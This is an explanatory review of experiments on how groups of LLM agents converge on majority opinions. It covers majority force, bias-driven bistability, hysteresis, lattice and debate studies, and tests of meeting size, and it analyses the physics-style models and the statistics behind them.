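In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) had agents choose between the letters k and z, with no reason to prefer either. Half of each group started with k and half with z. Randomly chosen agents then answered one at a time after seeing everyone else's letter. The prompt described the others as "friends" but didn't include an instruction to agree with them, and it left out the agent's own current letter.

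In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten answers each. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. With Llama 3 70B, groups moved towards agreement but did not reach unanimity in time.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose a given letter at each value of the collective opinion m. For nine of the ten models, the answers approximately followed

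P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

This is the first section's response curve with no bias. β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, is the same quantity as conformity strength. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents leaned slightly against small majorities.

Models tend to prefer some labels to others, even among single letters, so the researchers swapped the two letters at random between turns. This way, a preference for k helped each side equally often.

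### The size at which unanimity fails

For most of the models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for unanimity rises. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. Unanimity comes quickly only if this number is below one, which requires

β > ½ ln N.

The β needed for unanimity rises with group size, from about 2.0 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000, while the agents' actual β falls. The critical size is where the two meet. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with N below the critical size and exponentially above it, so in practice groups above the critical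 size never become unanimous.

One simulation began with a single group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents. Any group that failed to agree unanimously split in two by opinion, and the new groups tried again. This continued until the groups were small enough to become unanimous. One of the final groups, with 25 agents, agreed quickly.

The model's true transition is at β = 1, where a majority grows continuously from zero, so the collective opinion does not change abruptly. The value β = ½ ln N marks only a crossover in how long unanimity takes. Unanimity is also a very demanding criterion, since a population of 1,000 with β = 3 does not meet it even though only two or three members dissent at any one time.

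The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. When asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent, so the weaker models' failures were not due to an inability to tell which letter was ahead. The published version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), puts the critical size for advanced models above 1,000, larger than typical informal human groups. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, cautions that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a stream of simple choices.

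### A majority against the agents' own leaning

To test whether a group will settle on something its members would rather not choose, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues used 100 pairs of meaningful opinions instead of meaningless letters in their 2026 study of misalignment. Most pairs were political, such as capitalism and socialism, but one was pizza and pasta. The procedure was nearly the same, usually with 50 copies of one model. Because the preference for one side now mattered, the fitted curve used m + h in place of m, where h is the bias.

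An agent is equally likely to choose either side when m = −h. With h = 0.1, for example, this happens when 45 per cent of the others support A.

A group can hold a stable majority against its own bias only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This is the turning point that the previous discussion of bias located at m² = 1 − 1/β. To see how strong a preference a group can override, it helps to convert the boundary into the choices of an agent whose colleagues are evenly divided:

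| β | Largest bias that allows two stable states | How often an agent with that bias picks its preferred side when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

At β = 3, a majority for B can persist even among agents that would choose A nine times out of ten when the group is evenly split.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The paper lists the Gemini model as Gemini 2.5 Flash but gives the name of the model actually called as gemini-2.5-flash-lite. GPT-5 mini also follows majorities strongly, so its lower share presumably reflects stronger leanings of its own. The other six models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Larger models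 usually had a higher β than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

These percentages show how often a majority against the bias could last, not how often one would form. In the earlier example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, A needed about 40 per cent initial support. If 50 agents choose their starting opinions by tossing coins, A has about a 6 per cent chance of falling short.

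A majority that goes against the agents' bias is not necessarily wrong, although the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), describes the follow-up as showing that groups can make "the wrong decisions".

### Adding and removing stubborn agents

If a group has two stable states, a temporary disturbance should be able to move it permanently from one to the other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested this by adding agents that never changed their opinion, then removing them.

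For "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", adding 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 made the population switch sides, and it stayed there after they left. For "renewable energy" against "non-renewable energy", 225 stubborn agents were added, and the population returned to its original opinion once they left. The second pair serves as a control because it lies outside the boundary, where the theory predicts only one stable state. It shows that the agents don't simply keep whatever opinion they last held.

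The hysteresis loop with Gemma 3 27B, mentioned in the first section, used the gender pair. The researchers started with 30 stubborn agents supporting B, reduced the number to zero, added up to 30 supporting A, and then reversed the sequence. They ran this cycle three times. Across all the models, the switching points were close to those predicted from β and h.

The prediction follows from what each agent sees. If there are z stubborn agents for every regular one, all holding opinion s (+1 for A or −1 for B), the regular agents are at rest when

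m = tanh{β[(m + zs)/(1 + z) + h]}.

The stubborn agents shift the visible majority towards their side. They also weaken the regular agents' influence on one another, because they take up part of the list.

A loop is weaker evidence than the removal test for two reasons. First, the researchers ran only 50 update steps at each setting before measuring. If a step is one agent's answer, as in their description of the simulation, each agent answered about once, so some of the gap between the two directions could be lag. Second, a loop can appear even when an undisturbed population has only one stable state. With β = 3 and h = 0.5, the equation has one solution when z = 0, but three when there is one stubborn supporter of B for every two regular agents. To show that the undisturbed population is bistable, the loop has to include z = 0.

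*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) is a second report of hysteresis. In its experiments, 30 agents running Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B decided whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The chance of most of the population adopting the forecast fell steeply as it became less plausible. Near the transition, repeated runs under the same conditions ended with either high or low adoption. When the researchers added permanent believers and then removed them, full adoption persisted. The hysteresis loop was widest for implausible forecasts, which were as hard to remove as they were to establish.

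It is less clear whether the group causes this hysteresis. Banerjee and Moghaddas used one prompt for undecided agents and another for believers, who had to choose between MAINTAIN and ABANDON. Believers hardly ever abandoned a forecast, so the population may have kept its opinion because each agent was reluctant to change its mind. De Marzo's agents never saw their own previous opinion, so only the rest of the group could preserve it. The standard instructions in the Boston experiment also told an agent that it tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, which partly writes the threshold into the prompt.

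### Additive influence is enough for the jump

As the first section showed, this response curve is additive in log-odds, so the jump can occur without group interactions. In a group of 50 with β = 2, each other agent that switches from B to A multiplies an agent's odds of choosing A by about 1.18, whatever opinions the other 48 hold.

The argument holds for a group of fixed size. If a group grows from 50 to 500 with the same β, each colleague's effect on the log-odds falls by a factor of ten. This is dilution rather than reinforcement, and it can't produce the jump within a group of 50, but it means that influence measured in one group can't be applied to a group of another size.

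How influence changes with group size isn't settled. In the experiments with letters, β generally fell as groups grew. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias shrank. They checked only three opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The difference could come from the newer models, the meaningful labels or both.

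Group size matters on a social network, where some agents have many more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on Mistral 7B whether to share a political post, given how many of the accounts they followed had already shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. If 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

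So larger audiences made agents easier to persuade at the same percentage of sharers, which is roughly the opposite of a majority force that weakens with size. The two findings agree mainly in showing that size matters, although Baumann and Starnini regard them as consistent. The tasks also differ, because everyone in De Marzo's groups who doesn't support A supports B, while someone who hasn't shared a post may not oppose it.

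These measurements predicted how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. On the denser networks, the final number of sharers jumped once the initial proportion of sharers passed a threshold. In a random network with an average of five contacts per agent, that threshold was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the post. The prediction usually failed if every agent was given the response measured for an agent with 155 contacts. If that response depended on the percentage of contacts who had shared the post, posts spread through every network from the smallest starting group, but if it depended on the number of contacts, they hardly spread at all. A model that fits one fully connected group well can therefore give badly wrong tipping points in other networks.

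### What two parameters can hide

The cubic-term test showed that a moderate group effect is almost undetectable near an even split and takes many trials to measure near unanimity. A tanh curve may therefore look like a good fit while missing extra pressure from a nearly unanimous group.

Some evidence suggests that unanimity itself matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews experiments on whether models conform to wrong answers. In one, conformity fell when a single colleague broke the unanimity with a different wrong answer. One correct ally reduced conformity on visual tasks but increased it for most models on multiple-choice questions. A single β would not capture these differences.

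An S-shaped curve also doesn't show that agents need reinforcement from several others to change their minds, because purely additive influence gives the same shape in probabilities. Only a bend in the log-odds would be evidence of reinforcement. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) measured how often agents changed their minds as opposition grew and found an S-shaped curve. It compares this curve with those of complex contagion, in which adoption requires reinforcement from several people. Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret their S-shaped curve in the same way.

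Averaging can hide other behaviour. When De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no" as labels instead of letters, swapping them didn't remove the models' strong preference for "yes". The averaged curve fell in places as support for an option increased. Two rising curves can't have a falling average, so unless the dip was noise, agents were sometimes less likely to choose an option when more colleagues supported it. Baumann and Starnini found similar dips for agents with many contacts. A tanh curve with a positive β can't reproduce these dips because it always rises.

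In the experiments with letters, raising the sampling temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next word) from 0.2 to 1.0 hardly changed the curves for the three models tested. This is puzzling, because β should have fallen by a factor of five if sampling were the main source of randomness. Most likely, each model answers a given list almost deterministically, but changes its answer when the random names or their order change. The curve would then be an average over lists. It would still predict the group's behaviour, since every turn generates a new list, but we would learn less from it about how the model combines the opinions on a particular list.

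The wording of the prompt also affects the result. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested five wordings on three models. They found tanh curves throughout, but β and h shifted enough that a pair could be bistable under one wording and not under another. With letters, tanh fit Llama 3 70B's response poorly for two of the five prompts.

### Bare labels, identical agents and no arguments

De Marzo described the first experiment as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer" in an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026). He expected goals or rewards to make coordination easier. The second experiment added meaningful opinions, but its agents still saw only labels, and every regular agent in a population was a copy of the same model with the same instructions. An agent could weigh only the number of supporters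 on each side and its own preference.

Initial majorities do not always hold when agents differ and exchange arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave 32 agents different personas and had them discuss mathematics problems and political statements for eight rounds, in short messages that each gave one supporting reason. Initial majorities weakened or changed sides in up to 11 or 12 per cent of groups with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. On the mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one, so the number of supporters on each side was no longer enough to predict the outcome.

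Even so, a model with an individual bias for each agent and separate pairwise influences predicted opinions on new questions better than standard alternatives did. This suggests that pairwise influence explains much of the agents' opinions even when they give reasons. But El and colleagues did not vary a parameter to look for a jump, and accurate prediction doesn't rule out a smaller group effect.

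Most of the models in De Marzo's second study also answered with little or no reasoning. The researchers turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, gave Gemini a thinking budget of zero and set GPT-5 mini to minimal effort. More reasoning might weaken conformity, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the group's answers. According to work cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it is right or wrong.

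Bistability is possible on factual questions too. In the model proposed in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), agents adopt the answer with the most support, weighted by confidence. The correct answer wins only if enough agents hold it at the start, and the number needed depends on whether the others make the same mistake. If all agents are equally confident and all the wrong ones choose the same answer, more than half of the group must start out correct. If only half of the wrong agents choose that answer and the rest are spread over many others, just over a third is enough. In the experiments used to estimate the model, wrong agents were on average 95 per cent as confident as correct ones, so weighting by confidence gave the correct answer little advantage.

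## Lattices and small debates: bias, noise and gradual transitions

Fully connected populations can keep a majority opinion that goes against their members' own bias, which is why they switch sides abruptly and show hysteresis. Two studies that varied the sampling temperature found more gradual changes. In one, the agents agreed mainly because they were copies of one model that was biased towards a particular answer. This shared bias may also explain some of the agreement in the other.

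### Yes or no on a square grid

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a square grid and gave each a state of "yes" or "no". Opposite edges of the grid were joined, so every agent had four nearest neighbours. At each step, the program picked an agent at random and prompted it with its neighbours' states and the question "What state would you like to have?" The prompt attached no meaning to the states and included no reason to match other agents.

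The agents ran on three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B. Grids ranged from 10 by 10 to 24 by 24 agents, or up to 35 by 35 for Mistral, and sampling temperatures ranged from 0.05 to about 3.2. Llama and Phi populations became almost unanimous at low temperatures but agreed less as the temperature rose. Mistral populations could reach near-complete agreement at every temperature.

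Atoms in a magnet also line up at low temperatures, because each influences its neighbours. But agents that ignored their neighbours would line up too if they all preferred the word "yes". De Nobili used two methods to distinguish the influence of neighbours from a shared preference.

The first is a label swap. In half of the runs, the program exchanged "yes" and "no" both in the list of neighbours and when reading the reply, so that "yes" counted as −1 instead of +1. A preference for "yes" then pushes ordinary runs towards +1 and swapped runs towards −1, so averaging the two sets cancels it out. The preference remains in each run, because each agent still prefers the same word.

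At the temperature where opinion fluctuated most, Phi populations settled near +0.65 in ordinary runs and −0.65 when the labels were swapped, and Llama populations at about +0.8 and −0.8. The two sets of runs didn't overlap, so which side won depended on the labels. Mistral gave +1 and −0.5, which De Nobili attributes to its strong bias. That explanation seems incomplete. A perfect swap only renames the states of the same process, so even a strong preference for "yes" should produce mirror images. Something else must have differed between the two sets, perhaps the word order in the instruction or the handling of malformed replies.

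The second method measures bias and influence directly. Let k be the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, so that k is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. De Nobili recorded how often agents answered yes at each value and fitted a straight line:

log-odds of yes = 2(B + Jk).

Here B is the bias and J the influence of each neighbour. If agents ignored their neighbours, the line would be flat and J would be zero. If they had no favourite, they would be undecided when their neighbours were evenly split, and B would be zero.

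The bias B was much larger than J in all three models. Llama's B was about 2.8 at the lowest temperature, and its J was about 0.35. Phi's J was close to zero at every temperature, while its B fell from about 2.7 to almost nothing by a temperature of 0.3. Mistral's B was about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4 and declined slowly, and its J was between 0.1 and 0.2, with a large uncertainty.

The ratio of eight compares the bias with a single neighbour. Four Llama neighbours who agree have a combined effect of 1.4, or half the bias. That is still too little to change the agent's mind:

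| Neighbours saying yes | Log-odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 2.8 | 94% |

In the notation for fully connected populations, this agent has a conformity strength β of 4J = 1.4 and a bias h of 2.8/1.4 = 2. When h is above 1, an agent is more likely to choose the answer it is biased towards, even if every agent it can see holds the other one. A majority against the bias therefore cannot last at any β, so we would not expect hysteresis here.

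### A crossover, and exponents that don't match

Without bias, the Ising model on a square grid has a transition: a majority appears once J exceeds about 0.44. (In a fully connected population with the same total influence on each agent, β = 4J, the threshold is only β = 1, or J = 0.25.) With any fixed bias, there is no transition as the temperature falls, because the favoured side already has a majority, which just grows. Raising the sampling temperature in De Nobili's experiment weakened both bias and influence, at different rates in each model. None of the models combined strong influence with negligible bias, so the changes were gradual crossovers.

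A second argument concerns *susceptibility*, which measures how much the size of the majority fluctuates. It is the variance of |m|, multiplied by the number of agents and divided by the temperature. Susceptibility peaked in all three models, near 0.2 for Phi, between 0.4 and 0.5 for Llama, and between 1.0 and 1.2 for Mistral. At a true transition, the height of the peak grows as a power of the grid's side length, and that power is 1.75 for every two-dimensional system of the Ising type.

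The measured exponents were 1.02 ± 0.05 for Llama, 1.75 ± 0.13 for Phi and 2.01 ± 0.04 for Mistral. Doubling the side of the grid therefore raised the peak by a factor of about 2.0, 3.4 and 4.0 respectively. These values are hard to reconcile with a single kind of transition. Phi matches the Ising value, but De Nobili calls this a coincidence, since agents that hardly influence each other can't produce the long-range order behind that exponent. On this account, Phi matches because its bias disappears over a narrow range of temperatures.

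It is hard to see how a steep fall in bias could have this effect. If agents are independent, the variance of m is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so susceptibility at a given temperature doesn't grow with the grid. The growth must come either from influence that the straight-line fit missed or from differences between runs that don't shrink as the grid grows.

Differences between runs could account for most of Mistral's result. Pooling runs with |m| = 1 and runs with |m| = 0.5 gives a variance of about 0.06. If that gap persisted on the 35 by 35 grid at a temperature of 1.2, it would contribute about 64 to the susceptibility, out of a reported peak of about 80. This contribution is proportional to the number of agents, and so to the square of the grid's side length, which by itself gives an exponent of 2. The fitted exponents also call for caution because exploratory runs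 on grids with an odd number of agents per side gave different values, and each fit covers only a few grid sizes.

The finding about bias does not depend on the exponents, but the evidence for it is weaker at low temperatures, where nearly all agents said yes and opposing majorities were rare. For Mistral, De Nobili had to pool data from neighbouring temperatures to estimate J.

### Why agreement through a shared bias adds little evidence

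Suppose a judge answers A 80 per cent of the time when A is right and 40 per cent of the time when A is wrong. Hearing "A" from this judge doubles the odds that A is right. If five such judges make their mistakes independently and all say A, the odds rise 32-fold. But if the five are copies of one model, and whatever inclines one towards A on a given question inclines them all, the odds only double, because the other four answers could be predicted from the first.

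Real copies fall between these extremes. A vote over several samples averages out the errors that come from random sampling, but it can't remove an error that the model would make almost every time.

De Nobili also proposes B/J as a measure of how reliable a consensus is, arguing that agreement counts as evidence only when influence is at least as strong as bias. This doesn't follow, because agents that copy each other don't provide independent evidence either. If four agents adopt the first one's answer, the five answers are again worth about as much as one. Influence adds evidence when agents pass on reasons or information that the others lack, but the agents on the grid passed on only a yes or a no. B/J is better read as a measure of whether agreement comes from bias or from influence. The grid task also has no right answer, so it can't show whether a low ratio makes groups more accurate.

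### Portfolios and rival answers

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied more conventional debates at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.5. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets, read the others' proposals and revised their own. In the other, six agents, all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, chose the better of two answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Debates lasted seven rounds.

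Below a temperature of about 0.5, modest leanings in the first round became a biased consensus within one or two more rounds. Investor agents put more of their money into US assets, and GPT-3.5 judges favoured answers written by GPT-3.5. The investors' portfolios also earned less relative to a global share fund, and the judges agreed less often with human raters. At higher temperatures, answers were more varied, and both consensus and bias were weaker. Okawa found a similar pattern for investment in technology companies and for GPT-4's preference for its own answers.

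The evidence on performance is stronger for the judges, whose choices on 148 pairs of answers could be checked against human ratings. The portfolio returns cover only five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. If US shares lagged in those weeks, varied portfolios would look better than they were. The measures of bias also have problems. The share of money in US assets doesn't show what an unbiased share would be, and a GPT-4 judge that prefers GPT-4's answer may be choosing the better answer.

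### The threshold and two ways to blur it

Okawa explains these results with an equation very close to the one for fully connected populations. Writing c for how strongly an agent conforms to each colleague, z for the number of colleagues whose answers it reads, b for its bias and T for the temperature, the collective opinion after the next round is

m(next) = tanh[(czm + b)/T] + noise.

The conformity strength β is now cz/T. The theory predicts that a collective norm appears when β passes 1, so raising the temperature T, lowering the agents' conformity c, or reducing the number of colleagues z that each agent reads can prevent one. The noise term represents chance in a finite group. It makes the transition gradual instead of sharp, and it is larger when agents read fewer colleagues.

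But bias blurs the threshold as well, even in an infinitely large population. The table gives the resting value of m with no bias and with a slight bias of h = 0.1, in the earlier notation:

| Conformity strength β | m with no bias | m with slight bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

In the right-hand column, nothing special happens at β = 1. We would therefore expect a smooth change in a debate of ten or eleven agents, whether from the group's small size, from bias or from both. Okawa describes the observed change as the blurring of an underlying transition, but tested the effect of group size only in calculations and in simulations of simple agents, where the change became steeper as the population grew. Comparing, say, ten and a hundred language models on the same task would test the claim directly.

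The controlled experiments used simpler choices with no right answer. Agents picked one of two symbols, O or I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a task such as arranging the food for an event. Okawa added a bias by raising the score the model gives to one option. At low temperatures, even a small added bias led to near-unanimity, while at high temperatures it had much less effect. The pattern held for GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3.

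Sampling can produce much of this pattern without any conformity. Suppose a model picks O 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds of O by ten, so the model picks O 98 per cent of the time. If eleven such agents never read each other's answers, they would all pick O less than 1 per cent of the time at the higher temperature and 83 per cent of the time at the lower one.

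Two of Okawa's results help separate conformity from shared bias. Agreement was weaker when agents read fewer of their colleagues' answers, which should make no difference if they ignore those answers. But in the Jane and John task, conformity estimated from the changes between rounds was negative for GPT models, meaning that they tended to move slightly away from the majority. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still approached unanimity on that task at low temperatures, more likely because of shared bias, as on De Nobili's grid. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest positive conformity, and Llama models combined positive conformity with little gender bias, so influence probably contributed more to agreement in those groups.

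### Mixing models and temperatures

Different agents may respond most sharply at different points. Averaging their S-shaped response curves gives a flatter one, so Okawa predicts that mixed groups will change more gradually and agree less.

To test this, Okawa compared trios of identical agents with a trio of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, all at a temperature of 1.2. As the artificial bias varied, the final opinion m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical trios but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed one. Estimates of conformity and bias from the identical trios predicted the mixed result well. However, some of this narrowing would occur even if the agents did not influence each other, because pooling models with different favourites dilutes each favourite.

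Mixing temperatures had a smaller effect. For investments, Okawa compared a group at a temperature of 1.5 with one whose members ran at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The bias score fell from 0.918 to 0.898, and the return relative to the market rose from 1.52 to 1.61. For judging, mixing temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7 lowered the bias score from 0.895 to 0.876 and raised performance from 0.869 to 0.878. All four changes are in the hoped-for direction, but none exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The groups also remained heavily biased, since the maximum bias score is 1.

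In theory, diversity can add a jump to a transition when agents fall into two strongly opposed types, even if influence is purely pairwise. Take a large population with β = 3 in which half the agents have a bias of +0.5 and half have a bias of −0.5. The equation for mixed groups then has a stable even split as well as two stable states of near-unanimity, and a side needs about 75 per cent initial support to take over. If the two biases shrink below about 0.38 in size, the even split becomes unstable and the population jumps to a majority of about 98 per cent. Biases spread evenly around the middle are more likely to smooth a transition.

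### Why larger populations may behave differently

The first difference is that De Marzo and colleagues produced a jump by adding and removing stubborn agents, while both studies here varied temperature. The same population can respond smoothly to noise and abruptly to a change in bias. Neither De Nobili nor Okawa started a run from the population's final state at the previous setting, as one would to test for hysteresis.

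An agent in De Marzo and colleagues' standard population sees 49 others, compared with four on the grid and nine in the investment debate. Results from Baumann and Starnini suggest that an agent's own leaning matters more when it sees few peers. When one of three contacts had shared a post, their Mistral 7B agents shared it 82 per cent of the time if it supported gun ownership, but at most 23 per cent of the time for each of three other political posts. With many contacts, the agents' responses to the four posts were much more alike.

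Having few neighbours can also delay agreement. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that populations with four fixed neighbours per agent took up to twelve times as long to agree as fully connected ones. QwQ-32B had the largest delay, but with 16 neighbours per agent it took less than twice as long as when fully connected.

The prompts also differ in wording. On the grid, agents are asked what state they would *like*, whereas Okawa's investors and judges were told to revise their answers based on others' opinions. The choice of "yes" and "no" probably matters too, since other experiments have found a strong preference for "yes".

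The influence of a neighbour on Llama 3.1 8B may depend heavily on the experimental setup. On the grid, one neighbour switching from no to yes raised the model's log-odds of answering yes by at most about 1.4. In the discussions run by El and colleagues, a friendly neighbour switching sides changed the same model's log-odds by 3.9 on mathematics problems and 4.7 on political statements. Those agents had personas, read short arguments and knew which messages came from friends. The grid itself is unlikely to explain the weaker influence, because an equation that El and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o-mini agents on random networks also predicted individual changes of opinion on square lattices.

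El and colleagues report that their groups sat below a critical "social temperature", the point where a group wavers between indecision and a firm collective state. They varied this temperature, which is different from the sampling temperature, in the fitted equations without changing the prompts or the models. They describe the result as a finite-size analogue of a phase transition.

De Nobili's three models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and smaller models tend to conform less. De Marzo and colleagues also tested one of the three, Llama 3.1 8B. On the question of gender self-identification, where Gemma 3 27B had two stable states, Llama populations moved towards the same side from every starting point, so seeing 49 peers was not enough to produce lock-in.

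De Marzo and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 0.2, within the range where the grid populations and debates agreed most. They also tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at 0.1 and 0.5, and the response curves barely changed. On the grid, Phi goes all the way from strong bias to almost none over the same range. Temperature probably mattered less for De Marzo and colleagues' agents because new random names and a reshuffled list varied their responses at any temperature, as in the experiments with letters. The grid has only 16 possible lists of neighbours, so most of the variation has to come from sampling.

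Neither study varies group interaction separately from pairwise influence. Both equations add up the colleagues' effects on the log-odds, with no term for their joint effects. Okawa's sparser debates reduced both the number of pairwise contacts and the number of answers read together. De Nobili's update records would at least allow the earlier test for a bend in the log-odds, by showing whether four agreeing neighbours have more than twice the effect of a margin of two.

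## Same contacts, different meetings: a direct test of group format

Gu and colleagues varied how agents meet while holding their pairwise contacts fixed. With all six small language models in their main experiment, larger meetings moved opinion further towards the view that most members already held. But each additional member usually added less influence than the one before, whereas the simplicial models require members to reinforce each other.

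### Keeping every pair's contacts the same

When two agents join a three-agent debate, each agent reads four colleagues' arguments instead of two. If opinions then move further, the cause may be the larger meeting, or just that each agent has met more colleagues. Keeping the same five members and varying the size of their meetings doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the number of times each pair meets can also change. Each pair meets once if all five meet together once, but three times if every possible group of three meets once, because any of the other three members can join the pair.

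One solution is to hold the five-person meeting three times, and Gu and colleagues used this comparison as a supplementary test. Their main experiment adds a sixth member, so that they can also change who meets together without changing the size of any meeting. It has three schedules:

- **Base.** Members 1 to 5, the core, meet twice in each of their ten possible groups of three. Another four groups of three, two of which include member 6, meet five times each.
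- **Regrouped.** The ten core groups stay the same, but four different groups of three replace the other four.
- **Resized.** Six meetings of all five core members replace the 20 meetings of the core groups. The other four groups stay the same.

People can be regrouped without changing which pairs meet, and four groups are enough to do it. For example, groups 123, 145, 246 and 356 contain the same twelve pairs as groups 124, 135, 236 and 456. Regrouping and resizing each remove 60 pairwise contacts from the base schedule and put the same 60 back, so each pair meets the same number of times under all three schedules.

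The agents discussed 14 debate motions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment or subsidise space exploration. Each member had one human-written argument for each side and presented the one that matched its assigned stance. All members of a group ran on the same model. In every meeting, each member read the arguments of everyone else present and said whether it supported the motion. The researchers calculated the probability of support from the model's scores for the two answers. They averaged it over each member's meetings, then over the six members. For each motion, they tested all 64 combinations of stances with 30 different sets of members, which makes 161,280 configurations across the six models.

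Every meeting starts from the assigned stances, so nothing that happens in one meeting affects the next. Repeating a meeting only gives it more weight in the average.

### Larger meetings favour the majority

Resizing changed group support by 4.36 percentage points and regrouping by 2.59. These are root-mean-square figures, which measure the typical size of a change regardless of its direction. Resizing had the larger effect in all six models, and in 81 of the 84 combinations of model and motion. It also had the larger effect with five other models on six further motions. When the researchers scored full written answers instead of single words on two motions, resizing again had the larger effect in all six models.

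On average, resizing moved support 1.72 points towards the side that most core members started on (95 per cent interval 1.41 to 2.02). The shift ranged from 0.61 points for Qwen3.5-4B to 2.85 for Granite4.2-3B. It was more reliable when the majority supported the motion. Resizing raised support in every model when the core had three or four supporters, but lowered it in only 8 of 12 cases when the core had one or two.

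Regrouping moved support towards the majority by at most 0.03 points in any model. The design almost guarantees a shift this small. In the example above, swapping members 3 and 4 turns the first set of groups into the second. Since the experiment covers every combination of stances, such a swap should favour neither side on average.

Resizing also changes the weights in the average, which could in principle produce an effect by itself. The four groups that keep their size supply 10 of a core member's 22 answers under the base schedule, but 10 of 16 after resizing. The supplementary test avoids this problem because all its meetings change size. In that test, the difference between five-person meetings and groups of three ranged from 7 points for Qwen3.5-4B to 21 for Gemma4-E2B.

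These larger figures provide a check on the main experiment. In that experiment, six of a core member's 16 answers come from five-person meetings, and the core makes up five of the six members. If only meeting size mattered, the effect should appear at 5/6 × 6/16, or about 31 per cent, of its full strength. The published figures match this to within 4 per cent for every model, so the change in weights contributed very little. The 4.36 points therefore understate the effect of making all meetings larger.

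### A first response, not the end of a debate

Every meeting starts afresh, so we don't know whether the gain from larger meetings would grow over several rounds, as a small lead does in Galam's majority model, or would level off or disappear. The experiment also doesn't vary any parameter across a possible threshold, so it is evidence about the effect of group format but not about whether consensus is abrupt or false.

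The comparison is also imperfect because resizing cuts the number of meetings from 40 to 26 and gives agents in five-person meetings a longer prompt to read. Gu and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory analysis of measurements saved from a larger project. The effect is probably not a fluke, since it is consistent across models and motions, but an analysis planned in advance would leave less room for choosing how to measure it.

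### Why regrouping can matter even when influence adds up

Regrouping changes agents' average answer even though it exposes them to the same colleagues as often as before. A group interaction on the log-odds scale could cause this, but so could the S-shaped relationship between log-odds and probability.

Take an agent whose log-odds of supporting a motion are 2 when it is alone, which is a probability of 88 per cent. Each of two allies adds 2 to the log-odds, each of two opponents subtracts 2, and the effects simply add up. The agent attends two meetings with two colleagues each:

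| Schedule | First meeting | Second meeting | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally and one opponent in each | log-odds 2 (88%) | log-odds 2 (88%) | 88% |
| Both allies, then both opponents | log-odds 6 (99.8%) | log-odds −2 (12%) | 56% |

Two allies can only slightly raise a probability already at 88 per cent, but two opponents together lower it much more, because they move it down the steep part of the curve. Average support therefore differs by 32 points between the two cases, even though the agent has the same four contacts and its log-odds average 2 in both.

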